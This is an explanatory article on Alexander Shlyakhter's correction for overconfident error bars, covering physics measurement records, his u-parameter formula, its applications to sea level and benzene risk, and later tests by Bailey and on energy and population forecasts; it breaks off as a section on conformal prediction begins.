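# Shlyakhter's correction: widening error bars to allow for unsuspected errors

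## Error bars and the early evidence that they were too narrow

Shlyakhter's correction widens the error bar on an estimate to allow for mistakes the estimate's author does not know about. In *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (1994), the physicist Alexander Shlyakhter proposed comparing old measurements and projections with the more accurate values that came later. He would use the misses to work out how much too narrow the old error bars had been, then widen the error bars on new estimates of the same kind to match.

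Shlyakhter was writing for risk analysts, who estimate such things as the chance that a child gets cancer from contaminated soil. But the evidence starts in physics, because physicists measure the same quantities repeatedly over decades and nearly always publish an error bar, so anyone can check the old error bars against later measurements.

### What an error bar means

A physicist who measures a length might report 20.0 ± 0.1 cm, where 20.0 is the best estimate and 0.1 is the stated uncertainty. By convention, the stated uncertainty is usually one standard deviation, a measure of spread found by squaring each reading's distance from the average, averaging the squares, and taking the square root.

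Most people who see a ± sign picture a bell-shaped normal, or Gaussian, curve. On that curve about 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the centre and 95% lie within 1.96. The curve then falls so fast that only one value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations out, and only one in 1.7 million lies more than five out. The normal curve therefore gives a definite standard for judging old error bars. If a scientist gives many 95% ranges, about 95% of them should contain the true value. The share that do is called their coverage, and when coverage is lower than the stated confidence, the ranges are overconfident.

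The usual reason for expecting a normal curve is the central limit theorem. Roughly, if an error is the sum of many small, independent disturbances, and no handful of them dominates, its distribution is close to a normal curve, whatever the distributions of the individual disturbances. The average of many readings is a sum of this kind. Its standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of readings, so the average of a hundred readings has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single reading.

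All this works for random errors, which are equally likely to push a reading up or down. A companion chapter, *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994), also describes two other kinds of error. Systematic errors, such as those from an instrument that has expanded in the heat, usually push every reading the same way. Blunders are outright mistakes, such as a miscopied figure. Experimenters are supposed to remove blunders before calculating an uncertainty, but Shlyakhter cites an estimate that routine scientific data sets still contain 5 to 10% gross errors.

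The central limit theorem does not help with systematic error. It describes how averages scatter around the value on which the readings centre, and a systematic error shifts that value away from the true one. Suppose someone measures a room with a steel tape, and single readings scatter by about 1 mm. The average of a hundred readings then has a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. If heat has expanded the tape so that every reading is 0.5 mm short, the average is off by five stated standard deviations. Taking ten thousand readings makes the error bar more misleading, because the stated uncertainty drops to 0.01 mm while the average is still 0.5 mm short, which is fifty standard deviations.

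If the person with the tape knows about the heat, they can correct for it or widen the error bar. But nobody makes an allowance for an error they don't suspect. Shlyakhter points out that scientists discover the sources of systematic error gradually, as independent groups compare their results, so at any moment the published numbers still contain some unsuspected errors.

### Measuring a miss in units of the old error bar

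To compare misses across very different quantities, one needs a common unit, and the obvious one is the error bar itself. Write *A* for the old estimate, Δ for its stated uncertainty, and *a* for the true value. The normalized deviation is then

x = (a − A) / Δ

The true value is never available, so in practice *a* is a later measurement whose own uncertainty is small enough to ignore.

Shlyakhter's example is the mass of the electron. In 1961 the recommended value was 0.510976 ± 0.000007 MeV (millions of electronvolts, the unit particle physicists use for mass). By 1990 it was 0.51099906 MeV, with an uncertainty nearly fifty times smaller. The difference is 0.00002306 MeV, which is 3.3 times the 1961 uncertainty, so x = 3.3. The value in the Particle Data Group's *e MASS* listing, which includes the latest adjustment of the constants, is 0.51099895069 MeV and also gives x = 3.3.

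The 1961 value was very accurate, wrong by less than one part in twenty thousand, but its error bar was much less reliable. If the normal curve applied, a miss that large relative to its error bar would happen about once in a thousand tries. One striking example doesn't prove much, because people remember and retell the striking ones. We need to know how often such misses happen among all the estimates that somebody could have picked.

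### From complaints to counts

People suspected that physicists' error bars were too narrow long before Shlyakhter took up the problem. W. J. Youden advised the National Bureau of Standards, the American government's measurement laboratory, on the statistical design of experiments. In *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961), he wrote that when two laboratories independently measured the same constant, their values almost always differed by a large multiple of the error that either had estimated. He thought the calculated errors had no more to do with the real ones than "the promptness with which the investigator answered his mail".

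His explanation was the one in the tape example. Experimenters often based the stated error on a series of observations under carefully controlled conditions, and such readings show little besides the random scatter in one laboratory. But a disagreement between two laboratories shows only that at least one of them is wrong, not how far either is from the truth. The phrase "almost always" also doesn't give an exact frequency.

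In 1973, A. P. Bukhvostov of the Leningrad Nuclear Physics Institute compared old results from the 1964 tables of elementary particle properties with the values in the 1972 tables, which he treated as the truth. *On the probability distribution of the experimental results* (Bukhvostov, 1997) describes the method in English. He kept a result only if the new uncertainty was at least 2.5 times smaller than the old one. He excluded results that the compilers had marked as unreliable or preliminary, results with badly lopsided errors, and data on the very short-lived particles called resonances. Of the 209 measurements left, nine were more than three stated uncertainties from the later value, where a normal distribution would give fewer than one.

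The share of results at least x stated uncertainties from the truth was close to e^(−x). This distribution has a heavy tail, so large deviations are far more common than under the normal curve, and the mismatch grows with x.

| Miss of at least | Normal curve | Bukhvostov's exponential law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 stated uncertainties | 1 in 22 | 1 in 7 |
| 3 | 1 in 370 | 1 in 20 |
| 4 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 55 |
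| 5 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 150 |
| 6 | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 400 |

Bukhvostov tried keeping the normal curve and multiplying everyone's error bars by two or three, but the result didn't fit the data. A normal curve wide enough to account for the biggest errors predicts far too many medium-sized ones, because the actual distribution of errors has a different shape. Anyone who wants to correct error bars from past records therefore needs to know how the errors are distributed as well as their average size.

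Bukhvostov later repeated the exercise on a bigger sample, comparing the 1978 tables with those of 1994. Of 933 results, 65 were off by more than three times their stated uncertainty. The normal curve predicts two or three, and his own exponential law about 46. The exponential law fit well up to x = 3, but beyond that the real tail was even heavier. He suspected that systematic errors experimenters had noticed and allowed for distort the curve at moderate distances, while those they had overlooked produce the extreme misses.

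Bukhvostov's 1973 explanation for the exponential started from the fact that the stated uncertainty is itself an estimate and can be wrong. If some error bars are about right and others are much too small, the pooled misses follow a mixture of narrow and wide normal curves, which has a heavy tail. Shlyakhter later built his formula on this idea. Bukhvostov came to think it a weak spot, because a suitable assumption about how error bars go wrong can produce almost any tail. He also pointed out that the central limit theorem gives less support far from the centre than people assume, even with no systematic error. By his estimate, the normal curve can start to fail at a distance, in standard deviations, of about the sixth root of the number of independent disturbances. Relying on it out to four standard deviations would then require some four thousand disturbances of comparable size, which few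 experiments have.

The exponential law is best treated as a description of particle tables, and even that description has weaknesses. Bukhvostov combined masses, lifetimes, decay rates and many other quantities on the assumption that only x matters. He treated several results from one experiment as independent when they may not have been. The misses in the larger sample were also consistently somewhat above those in the smaller one, which he admitted might count against a single universal curve. These weaknesses don't come close to justifying the normal curve, which is wrong by a factor of about 20 at three stated uncertainties.

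M. Roos and colleagues, whose work Bukhvostov discusses, looked at 306 particle measurements and found a tail heavier than the normal curve's but thinner than Bukhvostov's. This is about what one would expect, because they tried to pick measurements free of systematic error and compared each result with the average of similar results from the same table. Any bias shared by all those results would also be in the average, so the comparison couldn't reveal it.

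### Recommended values and the surprise index

The best-known study of the period, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986, reprinted in 2002 in a collection on the psychology of judgement), has some good examples of shared bias. One is Robert Millikan's oil-drop experiment of 1912, which measured the charge of the electron. Fifteen years later, his result turned out to be off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations. He had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air, which biased all his measurements in the same direction, so measuring more drops would not have corrected the error.

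Another case is a number that measures how far certain particle decays depart from a symmetry between matter and antimatter. Six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate ones differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations, and when Henrion and Fischhoff wrote, nobody had found the fault in the experiments. Similarly, measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 km per second below today's. This is called the bandwagon effect. One plausible explanation is that experimenters look hard for mistakes when their result disagrees with earlier ones, and stop looking when it fits.

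The most uncomfortable part of their evidence also comes from the speed of light, because it involves recommended values. A single experimenter may leave some sources of error out of the error bar, and readers can allow for that, but the experts who recommend a value for general use try to include them all. *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a review draft from the US Climate Change Science Program, summarizes the record. For about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the one-standard-deviation error bar on the recommended speed of light did not contain the present best value. The draft reports similar results for Planck's constant, Avogadro's number, and the charge and mass of the electron. Even a correctly sized one-standard-deviation bar should miss about a third of the time, and a wrong value that stays in the tables for 25 years is closer to one miss than to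 25. Still, the same pattern in several of the most carefully studied numbers in science is hard to explain by chance.

To count such misses, Henrion and Fischhoff used the "surprise index", the share of later values that fall outside the old 98% range. For a normal distribution, that means more than 2.33 standard deviations from the old value. If error bars are the right width, the index should be 2%. Shlyakhter and Kammen (1992), in *Estimating the Range of Uncertainty in Future Development*, report that it was 7% for 306 particle estimates (92 lifetimes and 214 masses). Roos used a sample of the same size, so the two may well be largely the same measurements, and it would be rash to count them as separate confirmations. The index was higher for other physical quantities. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, put it between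 about 10 and 40% for the physical measurements in the study.

Those figures resemble what psychologists had found when they asked people for ranges on quantities that the experimenters could look up. According to Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 20 to 45% of the true values typically fell outside the 98% ranges. They note that weather forecasters, who make many similar predictions and quickly find out whether they were right, are well calibrated. Someone who measures a fundamental constant may wait decades to learn whether the error bars were right.

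### How Shlyakhter came to the question

Shlyakhter trained as a nuclear physicist in Leningrad and worked at the Leningrad Nuclear Physics Institute from 1977 to 1988. This was also Bukhvostov's institute, and it had issued the 1973 study as a preprint in Russian, so Shlyakhter may have learned of the study there. The list of papers on *Alexander Shlyakhter's home page* begins with a 1976 article in *Nature* that used the remains of a natural nuclear reactor at Oklo, in Gabon, to test whether the constants of nuclear physics had changed over time. The papers listed after his move to Harvard in 1989 are about Chernobyl, radiation and cancer, and climate change.

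In these newer subjects, extreme outcomes mattered most. In their 1992 paper, Shlyakhter and Daniel Kammen, a fellow Harvard physicist, started from a projection that the sea would rise by 33 ± 32 cm by 2050 and asked how likely a rise of 150 cm was. On the normal curve, the chance is about one in eight thousand. They thought the history of physical measurements gave good reason not to believe that figure.

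## Shlyakhter's error records and the correction he drew from them, 1992 to 1994

To better estimate the chance of a 150 cm rise, Shlyakhter and Kammen needed old estimates with error bars and the values later found to be correct. Between 1992 and 1994, Shlyakhter and his colleagues compiled six main sets. The table gives the size of each set and its value of u, which measures how unreliable the error bars were. If u is 0, the stated uncertainties are right and misses follow the normal curve. The larger u is, the more often large misses happen.

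| Kind of estimate | Size of the set | u |
|---|---|---|
| Masses and lifetimes of elementary particles | 79 pairs of old and new values | about 1 |
| Magnetic moments of excited nuclei | 185 pairs | about 1 |
| Neutron scattering lengths | 76 pairs | about 1 |
| Uranium in soil at Fernald, Ohio | about 200 repeated tests | about 1 |
| UN projections of national populations in 1985 | 114 or 133 countries | about 3 |
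| US projections of energy supply and use in 1990 | about 180 sectors, projected in three different years | about 3 |

### Compiling the records

For the physics sets, Shlyakhter paired the earliest measurement of each quantity with the most recent one and calculated x, the difference between them divided by the old error bar. He kept a pair only if the new error bar was at least four times narrower than the old one, which made the new value a good enough substitute for the true value. In a 1993 conference paper, *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, he estimated that ignoring the new value's uncertainty distorted the results by about 3%. He also dropped pairs with an x of 10 or more, because he thought the old measurement must have contained a major mistake. Dropping these largest misses affects the tail he fitted to the remaining pairs, but he found that changing either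 limit made little difference.

In the remaining pairs, 15 to 30% of the later values differed from the old ones by more than two stated uncertainties, compared with 5% under a normal distribution. About 5% differed by more than four, which is some 700 times the share under a normal distribution and nearly three times the share under Bukhvostov's exponential law.

Physicists didn't seem to get better at estimating their uncertainty with practice. Shlyakhter compared successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime with the average of four results from 1990. The measurements moved closer to that average over the years, but their error bars shrank too, so the differences from that average stayed just as large relative to the stated uncertainty.

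Routine environmental measurements are harder to check, because laboratories rarely test the same sample twice. Laboratories did retest soil from around a closed uranium plant at Fernald, because lawyers wanted to establish that the data were credible enough for litigation. The errors looked much like those in nuclear physics. The original testers had overlooked the uncertainty in how much uranium their chemical procedure extracted from the soil, an example of an unsuspected error.

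Still, the soil data are weaker evidence than the physics sets, because Shlyakhter doesn't mention requiring the new tests to be more precise than the old ones. If the old and new tests were equally precise and every error bar were right, about 16% of pairs would still differ by more than two old error bars. But only about 0.5% would differ by more than four, so equal precision can't explain a long tail.

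Forecasters usually gave a low, a middle and a high figure, but no standard deviation. Shlyakhter therefore treated the low-to-high range as a 68% range and counted half its width as one stated uncertainty.

His energy data were projections for 1990 made in 1983, 1985 and 1987 and published in the *Annual Energy Outlook*, a US government publication. In about a quarter of the cases, x was above 100. He left these out because he thought no reasonable uncertainty in the model's inputs could account for them, but they were the worst failures for anyone who relied on the projections. The remaining cases gave u = 3.4. The 1987 projections, made only three years ahead, were somewhat more accurate than the 1983 ones, but their ranges were also narrower, so large errors relative to the range were just as common. Some analysts use a triangular distribution for such ranges. Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues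 (1994), in *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*, found that it did even worse than the normal curve because it assigns zero probability to outcomes outside the range.

An earlier set of energy forecasts had given a much smaller u. In a 1992 letter to *Nature*, *Sea-level rise or fall?*, Shlyakhter and Kammen put u at about 1 for 69 forecasts of American energy demand in the year 2000, which was still eight years away. According to their discussion paper of the same year, they used the average of eight forecasts from 1990 as the true value and took the error bars from the scatter among forecasts of similar date. So they were measuring how far forecasters had changed their minds, and the later set is much better evidence about actual errors.

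The population data cover UN projections for 1985. Here too Shlyakhter dropped countries with an x of 10 or more. Some had an x as high as 300, because of unexpected migration (often of war refugees), unreliable censuses or politically motivated reporting. Even the projections for the 37 industrialized countries, whose data are generally better, did only slightly better than the rest.

His two 1994 papers differ on this set. The main paper describes projections made in 1973 for 114 countries, while the companion chapter describes projections made in 1972 for 133 countries. The date is probably 1973. Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, lists the UN's projections from this period, and the list includes a set "as assessed in 1973" but none from 1972.

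### From the misses to a formula

Shlyakhter needed a curve that could describe all these sets and still reduce to the normal curve when the error bars were right. Bukhvostov had already found that stretching the normal curve didn't work, so Shlyakhter assumed that each error follows a normal curve whose true standard deviation is t times the stated one, where t varies from one estimate to the next.

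Because experts are mostly overconfident, Shlyakhter assumed that t is never below 1. He gave the distribution of t above 1 the shape of the right-hand half of a normal curve with spread u. Half of all error bars are then at least 1.7 times too narrow if u = 1, and at least three times too narrow if u = 3.

The chance of a miss of at least x stated uncertainties, in either direction, is then

S(x) = (√(2/π) / u) · ∫ from 1 to ∞ of exp(−(t − 1)² / (2u²)) · erfc(x / (t√2)) dt

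The erfc term, the complementary error function, is the chance that a normal error with standard deviation t is at least x in size. The formula weights this chance by how common each t is, and the integral adds up the results.

The tail is so heavy because most very large misses combine an error bar that is too narrow with a fairly large error. For example, with u = 1, a result might miss by nine stated uncertainties. If the error bar is right, this requires an error of nine standard deviations, whose probability is roughly proportional to exp(−9²/2), or exp(−40.5). If the error bar is three times too narrow, an error of three true standard deviations is enough. The probability of that error contributes a factor of exp(−3²/2), or exp(−4.5), and the probability of such a narrow error bar contributes exp(−(3 − 1)²/2), or exp(−2). Their product is exp(−6.5), which is vastly larger than exp(−40.5).

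When x is large, the integral comes mostly from large values of t, for which (t − 1)² is roughly t² and the two exponents add up to about x²/(2t²) + t²/(2u²). This sum is smallest at the saddle point, t² = ux, where it equals x/u. Values of t near that point contribute most of the integral, so the tail eventually declines exponentially, like exp(−x/u), whereas the normal curve declines like exp(−x²/2).

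For practical use, Shlyakhter gives a shortcut that works when u is at least 1 and x is at least 3:

S(x) ≈ exp(−x / (0.7u + 0.6))

A 95% range ends where S(x) = 0.05. On the normal curve, it extends 1.96 stated uncertainties each way. With u = 1 it extends about 3.8, and with u = 3 the shortcut gives about 8. The safety factor for a 95% range is therefore about 2 when u = 1 and about 4 when u = 3. Higher-confidence ranges need larger factors because the corrected curve has a different shape from the normal one. At u = 1, a 99.9% range needs a factor of about 2.7.

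The half-normal shape for t is a convenient guess. Shlyakhter and Kammen had first cut it off at 0, which allowed for some error bars that were too wide, and they acknowledged that other shapes might fit as well. Bukhvostov later saw this as the approach's weak spot. The formula also assumes that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, so it can't correct a forecaster who is always too optimistic. It makes most sense to treat u as a summary of past misses rather than a discovery about how error bars go wrong.

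The fit is also least certain at large x, where it matters most. For the physics data, a formal test failed to reject an exponential curve only when Shlyakhter limited the data to x below 4. He got better fits by treating positive and negative misses separately, and he thought Lévy distributions, a heavy-tailed family that includes the normal curve, were a more promising description. But he decided that a simple one-parameter curve was enough for setting safety factors.

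### What the low and high figures meant

The value of u for forecasts depends heavily on the probability that the low-to-high range is assumed to cover. Suppose the outcome misses the middle figure by three times the range's half-width. If the range covers 68%, x is 3. If it covers 50%, the standard deviation is larger and x is only 2, while if it covers 95%, x is almost 6. By the shortcut, misses that give u = 3 under the 68% assumption would give about 1.7 under the 50% assumption and 6.7 under the 95% assumption.

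In 1992, Shlyakhter and Kammen took the UN's figures as a 50% range and put u at about 3. In 1993, in *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events*, they took them as a 68% range and again put u at about 3. The change makes every x about 1.5 times as large, so at least one of these fits must be rough. It would also push more countries past the cut-off of 10. That may be why the number of countries fell from 133 to 114, if the papers that still say 133 kept the old count.

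The UN attached no probability to the range. The National Research Council, in *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), argued that no consistent probability exists, because the high figures assume that fertility is high in every country and every year at once, when in reality some of the errors cancel out. The Council checked nine rounds of UN projections and found that the actual world population fell inside the range 70% of the time. For regional populations, the share was under 20% for projections five years ahead and about 40% for those of twenty years or more. So the 68% reading is about right for the world but much too high for its regions. The UN first issued official projections with probabilities in July 2014, according to *The United Nations Probabilistic Population Projections* (2015).

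Keilman explains that the UN's high and low figures differed only in their assumptions about fertility. They shared one assumption about mortality and usually one about migration, so the range made no allowance for unexpected migration, which caused some of the worst forecast errors. Kaack et al. (2017) note that the alternative scenarios in energy outlooks typically have no probabilities attached either.

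The value u = 3 therefore doesn't prove that the UN's demographers were badly overconfident, since they never promised 68% coverage. But Shlyakhter was also concerned with people who use projections. They tend to assume that the truth will fall between the low and high figures, so they are misled when it doesn't, whatever the forecasters intended.

The choice of reading also affects the final correction less than it affects u. Reading the old ranges as 95% ranges makes u larger but each stated uncertainty smaller, and the two changes nearly cancel. With either reading, the corrected 95% range extends about eight times as far from the middle figure as the original low or high figure did. The changes cancel only if one reads the old and new ranges the same way, which Shlyakhter and Kammen didn't do.

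### Applying the correction

Shlyakhter proposed a procedure with three steps:

1. Find a set of old estimates with stated uncertainties and known outcomes, calculate x for each, and plot how often the misses exceed each size.
2. Compare the plot with the family of curves from the formula, and choose the u that fits best.
3. Use that u to widen the range around the new estimate.

Choosing the old estimates to use as the reference class for the new one takes the most judgement. Shlyakhter admitted that analysts would usually have only partly relevant records, and advised them to use the set that most closely resembled their problem. He accepted that a default factor ignores the details of each study, so a careful study's error bars are widened by the same factor as a careless one's. For this reason, he wanted analysts to calculate the uncertainty by a standard method, apply the safety factor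 last and state it separately, so that anyone who disagreed with it could remove it. He thought it would often be even better for the experts to include such factors themselves than to leave this to the decision-makers.

Shlyakhter and Kammen applied the correction to a UN projection for the population of France in 2005. The middle figure was 58.9 million, with a range from about 58.0 to 59.7 million. They multiplied the distance from the middle to each end by 4.1, the factor for u = 3, and got a 95% range of 55.2 to 62.1 million.

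To do this, they read the new UN range as a 95% range, although they had read the old ones as 68% ranges. They said this allowed for the "(hopefully) improved reliability" of recent forecasts. Their own records give little support for that hope, because neither the energy forecasts nor the neutron measurements had become more reliable relative to their error bars. Reading the new range as a 68% range too would have given a 95% range of roughly 51 to 65 million, about twice as wide.

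### Sea level and benzene

Shlyakhter and Kammen began with a sea-level projection from a 1989 paper by J. Oerlemans. Sea-level projections had no long record of outcomes, so the two men used the value u = 1 from physics. They considered this a lower limit, since Oerlemans's error bar also left out uncertainties about future population growth and energy use. According to Shlyakhter, the chance of a rise of more than 150 cm by 2050 was 5.1 in a million on the normal curve and 1.8% after the correction, about 3,400 times higher. He thought policy should be based on the 1.8% figure.

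The normal-curve figure of 5.1 in a million doesn't match the projection he quotes. With 33 ± 32 cm, a rise of 150 cm is (150 − 33)/32, or 3.7, stated uncertainties above the middle, which gives the earlier figure of about one in eight thousand. The figure he gives would require about 4.4 stated uncertainties.

A figure caption in the 1993 paper almost certainly explains the difference. When Shlyakhter and Kammen fitted their own curve to Oerlemans's calculation, they got 33 ± 26 cm. That puts 150 cm about 4.5 stated uncertainties out, which agrees with 4.4 to within rounding. The same fit accounts for the 0.5% chance that *Sea-level rise or fall?* gives, on the normal curve, for a rise above 1 m. With ± 32 cm, that chance would be 1.8%. Shlyakhter and Kammen seem to have quoted Oerlemans's error bar but calculated with their own.

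With ± 32 cm throughout, the correction raises the chance of a 150 cm rise from 1.3 in 10,000 to about 3%, roughly a 230-fold increase, so the published comparison greatly exaggerates the effect. The choice of error bar barely affects the corrected probability, but it changes the normal-curve probability by a factor of 25. The choice of u affects the corrected probability more. With u = 3, the value for population and energy forecasts, it would be about 12%.

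Heavy tails can also extend into outcomes that make no physical sense. In his 1993 conference paper, Shlyakhter applied the correction to the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. On the normal curve, the warming had a 1% chance of exceeding 5°C. With u = 1, that threshold rose to 10°C. Above 10°C, the simple formula he used for climate feedbacks leads to runaway warming, though he expected other feedbacks to limit it eventually. He suggested cutting off the tail where outside knowledge rules out extreme values, but acknowledged that such knowledge seldom gives a sharp limit.

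His example in the main 1994 paper was the lifetime cancer risk to children who swallow soil contaminated with benzene. The risk is a product of several uncertain quantities, including the concentration of benzene, the amount of soil a child swallows and the potency of benzene as a carcinogen. Shlyakhter ran 1,000 random trials for each of several values of u. With u = 1, the 95th percentile of the risk was about nine in a billion. His inputs imply about 1.4 in a billion without the correction, so doubling the error bar raised the upper estimate about sixfold. The effect is this large because the error bars on these quantities are multiplicative, so doubling one squares the factor by which the estimate might be wrong.

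Risk analysts already had a cruder way of being cautious: they gave every input a pessimistic value and multiplied these values together. In this case the method produced almost the same figure as u = 1. Shlyakhter called this a coincidence and warned that in other cases the method might not be cautious enough.

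## Later tests, rival methods and objections

### A test on 41,000 measurements

Shlyakhter's three physics data sets held only 340 pairs in total, too few to show how often very large misses happen. In *Not Normal*, the physicist David Bailey (2017) used about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medical trials, particle physics, nuclear physics and interlaboratory comparisons. In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories measure the same thing, such as the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. Bailey required at least five measurements of each quantity, and he kept results that their authors had later corrected or retracted.

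He didn't treat any value as the truth. Instead he compared every measurement of a quantity with every other, and divided the difference by the combined uncertainty of the two:

z = |A₁ − A₂| / √(Δ₁² + Δ₂²)

If errors were normally distributed and the error bars were right, z would exceed 1.96 in 5% of pairs. The last column of the table gives the value that z actually exceeded in 5% of pairs. The second row gives the corresponding figures from Shlyakhter's full formula with u = 1, the value he found for physics.

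| | Beyond 1 | Beyond 3 | Beyond 5 | Beyond 10 | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 32% | 0.3% | 0.00006% | practically never | 1.96 |
| Formula with u = 1 | 55% | 11% | 1.8% | 0.02% | 3.8 |
| Particle physics | 41% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 4.0 |
| Medicine | 47% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 3.5 |
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 58% | 23% | 12% | 4.2% | 9.0 |

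In all four fields, the best fit was a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails fall at a rate set by a number called the degrees of freedom, ν. Far from the centre, the chance of a difference greater than z is roughly proportional to 1/z^ν, so with ν = 2, doubling the distance divides the chance by only four. A normal curve corresponds to an infinite ν. The fitted values were 1.6 for the interlaboratory comparisons, 2.0 for nuclear physics, 2.8 for particle physics and 3.3 for medicine.

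Old, crude experiments can't explain the heavy tails, because the tails are heaviest in the interlaboratory comparisons, where 93% of the data were less than 16 years old. Selective publication doesn't explain them either. If errors were normally distributed, journals would have to reject millions of studies to end up with one false result off by five standard deviations.

In physics, the true tails are probably heavier than the table suggests. Physicists' results agreed better when they were published close together, as the bandwagon effect would produce. Mistakes shared between measurements also keep z small.

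### Where the exponential curve fails

Shlyakhter's correction works well for 95% ranges. His bound of 3.8 uncertainties is close to Bailey's 3.7 for particle physics and 4.0 for nuclear physics, so doubling the error bar is about right in both fields. But the agreement is partly due to the predicted and observed curves, which have different shapes, crossing near that point. The formula predicts too many misses closer to the centre, because it assumes that no error bar is ever too wide, and far too few further out. Beyond 10 uncertainties, the shortcut predicts about 0.05% of results and the full formula less than half of that, while Bailey found 0.4% in particle physics and 0.9% in nuclear physics. A 99% range in nuclear physics would have to extend nearly ten uncertainties each way, but the shortcut gives only about six.

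The comparison is inexact because Shlyakhter divided by the old error bar alone and Bailey by the combined one, but this makes little difference to the conclusion. When two results are equally precise, Bailey's z is smaller than Shlyakhter's x by a factor of 1.4, though in Bailey's pairs either result may be the wrong one. Bailey also estimated how single measurements scatter, which is closer to what Shlyakhter studied. His fitted curves for single measurements imply a 95% bound of about 3.3 in both fields, and the chance of a value beyond 10 is about 0.4% for particle physics and 0.7% for nuclear physics.

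Shlyakhter couldn't have seen this part of the tail, because he dropped every pair with an x of 10 or more. Bailey points out that every study reporting exponential tails in nuclear and particle physics had excluded some measurements. The largest study, by M. Jeng in 2007, left out the 20% of the data that disagreed most. Even so, all these studies found more misses beyond an x of about 5 than an exponential curve would give. Bukhvostov had seen the same excess from an x of 3 onwards.

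Dropping large misses was a bigger problem in the forecasting sets. Shlyakhter kept 114 of the 164 countries in the UN projections. The projections for the other 50 missed by at least ten times the half-width of the UN's range. His corrected 95% range for u = 3 extends about eight half-widths, so it would have missed all 50 and covered at most 70% of the countries. About a quarter of the energy projections missed by more than a hundred half-widths, so the corrected range could have covered at most about 75% of them. Leaving out such cases is reasonable if an analyst can recognize them in advance, for example because a country is at war. Otherwise the corrected range is still too narrow.

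The largest disagreement in the interlaboratory data was an obvious blunder. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 units when the true value was about 31. But excellent experimenters also make very large errors. In 1996 a team at PTB, Germany's national measurement institute, published a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 stated uncertainties from the accepted one. It took eight years to trace the error to a plausible but wrong assumption about one part of the apparatus.

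Bailey explains the power law by the way experimenters look for unsuspected errors. They repeat a measurement under changed conditions and see whether the results agree. Suppose a hidden fault shifts each repeat by a random amount, typically t error bars. Two repeats may still agree to within an error bar by chance, with a probability roughly proportional to 1/t. For three repeats, the probability is roughly proportional to 1/t². Large faults are less likely to go undetected than small ones, but the probability falls only as a power of their size, and that power is low when there are few independent checks. These checks can't detect a fault that shifts every repeat equally.

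This mechanism is plausible and fits the small values of ν, since truly independent checks are hard to make. The mechanism also depends on an assumption about how common faults of each size are to begin with. Bailey assumes another power law, and cites similar patterns in power-grid failures and nuclear accidents. A different assumption would give a different tail, which was Bukhvostov's complaint about earlier explanations of this kind.

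Six leading national laboratories, including PTB, did much better when measuring physical standards such as length and mass. Their ν was about 10, and their 95% ranges needed almost no widening. However, they compare results regularly and share methods, so they may agree more closely with one another than with the truth. When the same laboratories did chemical analyses, such as measuring the mercury in salmon, ν was about 2. Their 95% ranges would have had to be nearly three times as wide, so no single widening factor suits both kinds of work, even within one institution.

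### Energy and population forecasts since 1994

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) still publishes the outlook that supplied Shlyakhter's energy data. Its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) compares past projections with what happened. American energy use stayed roughly flat from the mid-2000s, while successive outlooks projected higher use. Coal declined faster than in the main projection and most of the alternatives. In some years, natural gas production exceeded even the level projected in the scenario that assumed unusually plentiful supply. Projections of nuclear generation and electricity prices came much closer.

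Some of these misses occur because the main projection assumes that current laws stay in force and that temporary measures expire on schedule. Congress kept extending the tax credits for wind and solar power, so the outlooks kept underestimating both. Errors like these run in the same direction for years, whereas Shlyakhter's formula treats overestimates and underestimates as equally likely.

Analysts can ignore the published scenarios and base the width of the range on past errors. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested this on 18 quantities in the EIA's outlooks. They measured the typical size of the errors from 1985 to 2002, built ranges around the projections published between 2003 and 2014, and scored them on how narrow they were and how well they matched the outcomes. A normal curve with the same spread as the past errors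 scored better than the scenarios on all 18 quantities. This was a tougher test than Shlyakhter and his colleagues had given their own corrected energy ranges, which they never checked against outcomes not used to build them.

Kaack and colleagues set the normal curve's width from the errors themselves, so a forecaster's overconfidence couldn't make it too narrow. This helps explain why the curve did so well despite the earlier evidence against it, since many of Shlyakhter's largest deviations were large because the stated range was tiny. Also, the EIA's record offers only about 30 outlooks, so the test provides little evidence about rare, extreme errors, and Kaack and colleagues warn that a normal curve may understate them.

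Forecasters in some fields do build ranges from past errors, as in the cone on American hurricane maps and some inflation forecasts. The EIA has the numbers to do this, since its *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* tabulates the standard deviations of its forecast errors. But its main outlook still consists of scenarios. According to the *AEO2026 Release Presentation* (2026), the latest edition has a baseline and ten side cases, and the EIA describes the results as what could happen under certain assumptions, not as predictions.

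The UN has attached probabilities to its official population ranges since 2014. It bases the ranges on statistical models of past changes in fertility and mortality, rather than on the errors in its own earlier projections. Only about a dozen years have passed, too few to test ranges that extend over several decades.

Short-term forecasts of deaths are easier to check. *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* reports that, for 23 countries in 2016 to 2018, two kinds of 95% range built from past errors covered 91% and 86% of the outcomes, while ranges from a conventional statistical model covered 93%. Ranges built from past errors can also be too narrow, though by much less than the ranges that worried Shlyakhter.

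### Conformal prediction and errors in the error estimate

Conformal prediction, a method now popular in machine learning, resembles Shlyakhter's procedure without the curve. One version works like this:

1. Collect n past estimates with known outcomes, and calculate the size of the normalized deviation for each.
2. Sort these from smallest to largest. For a 95% range, take the one in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
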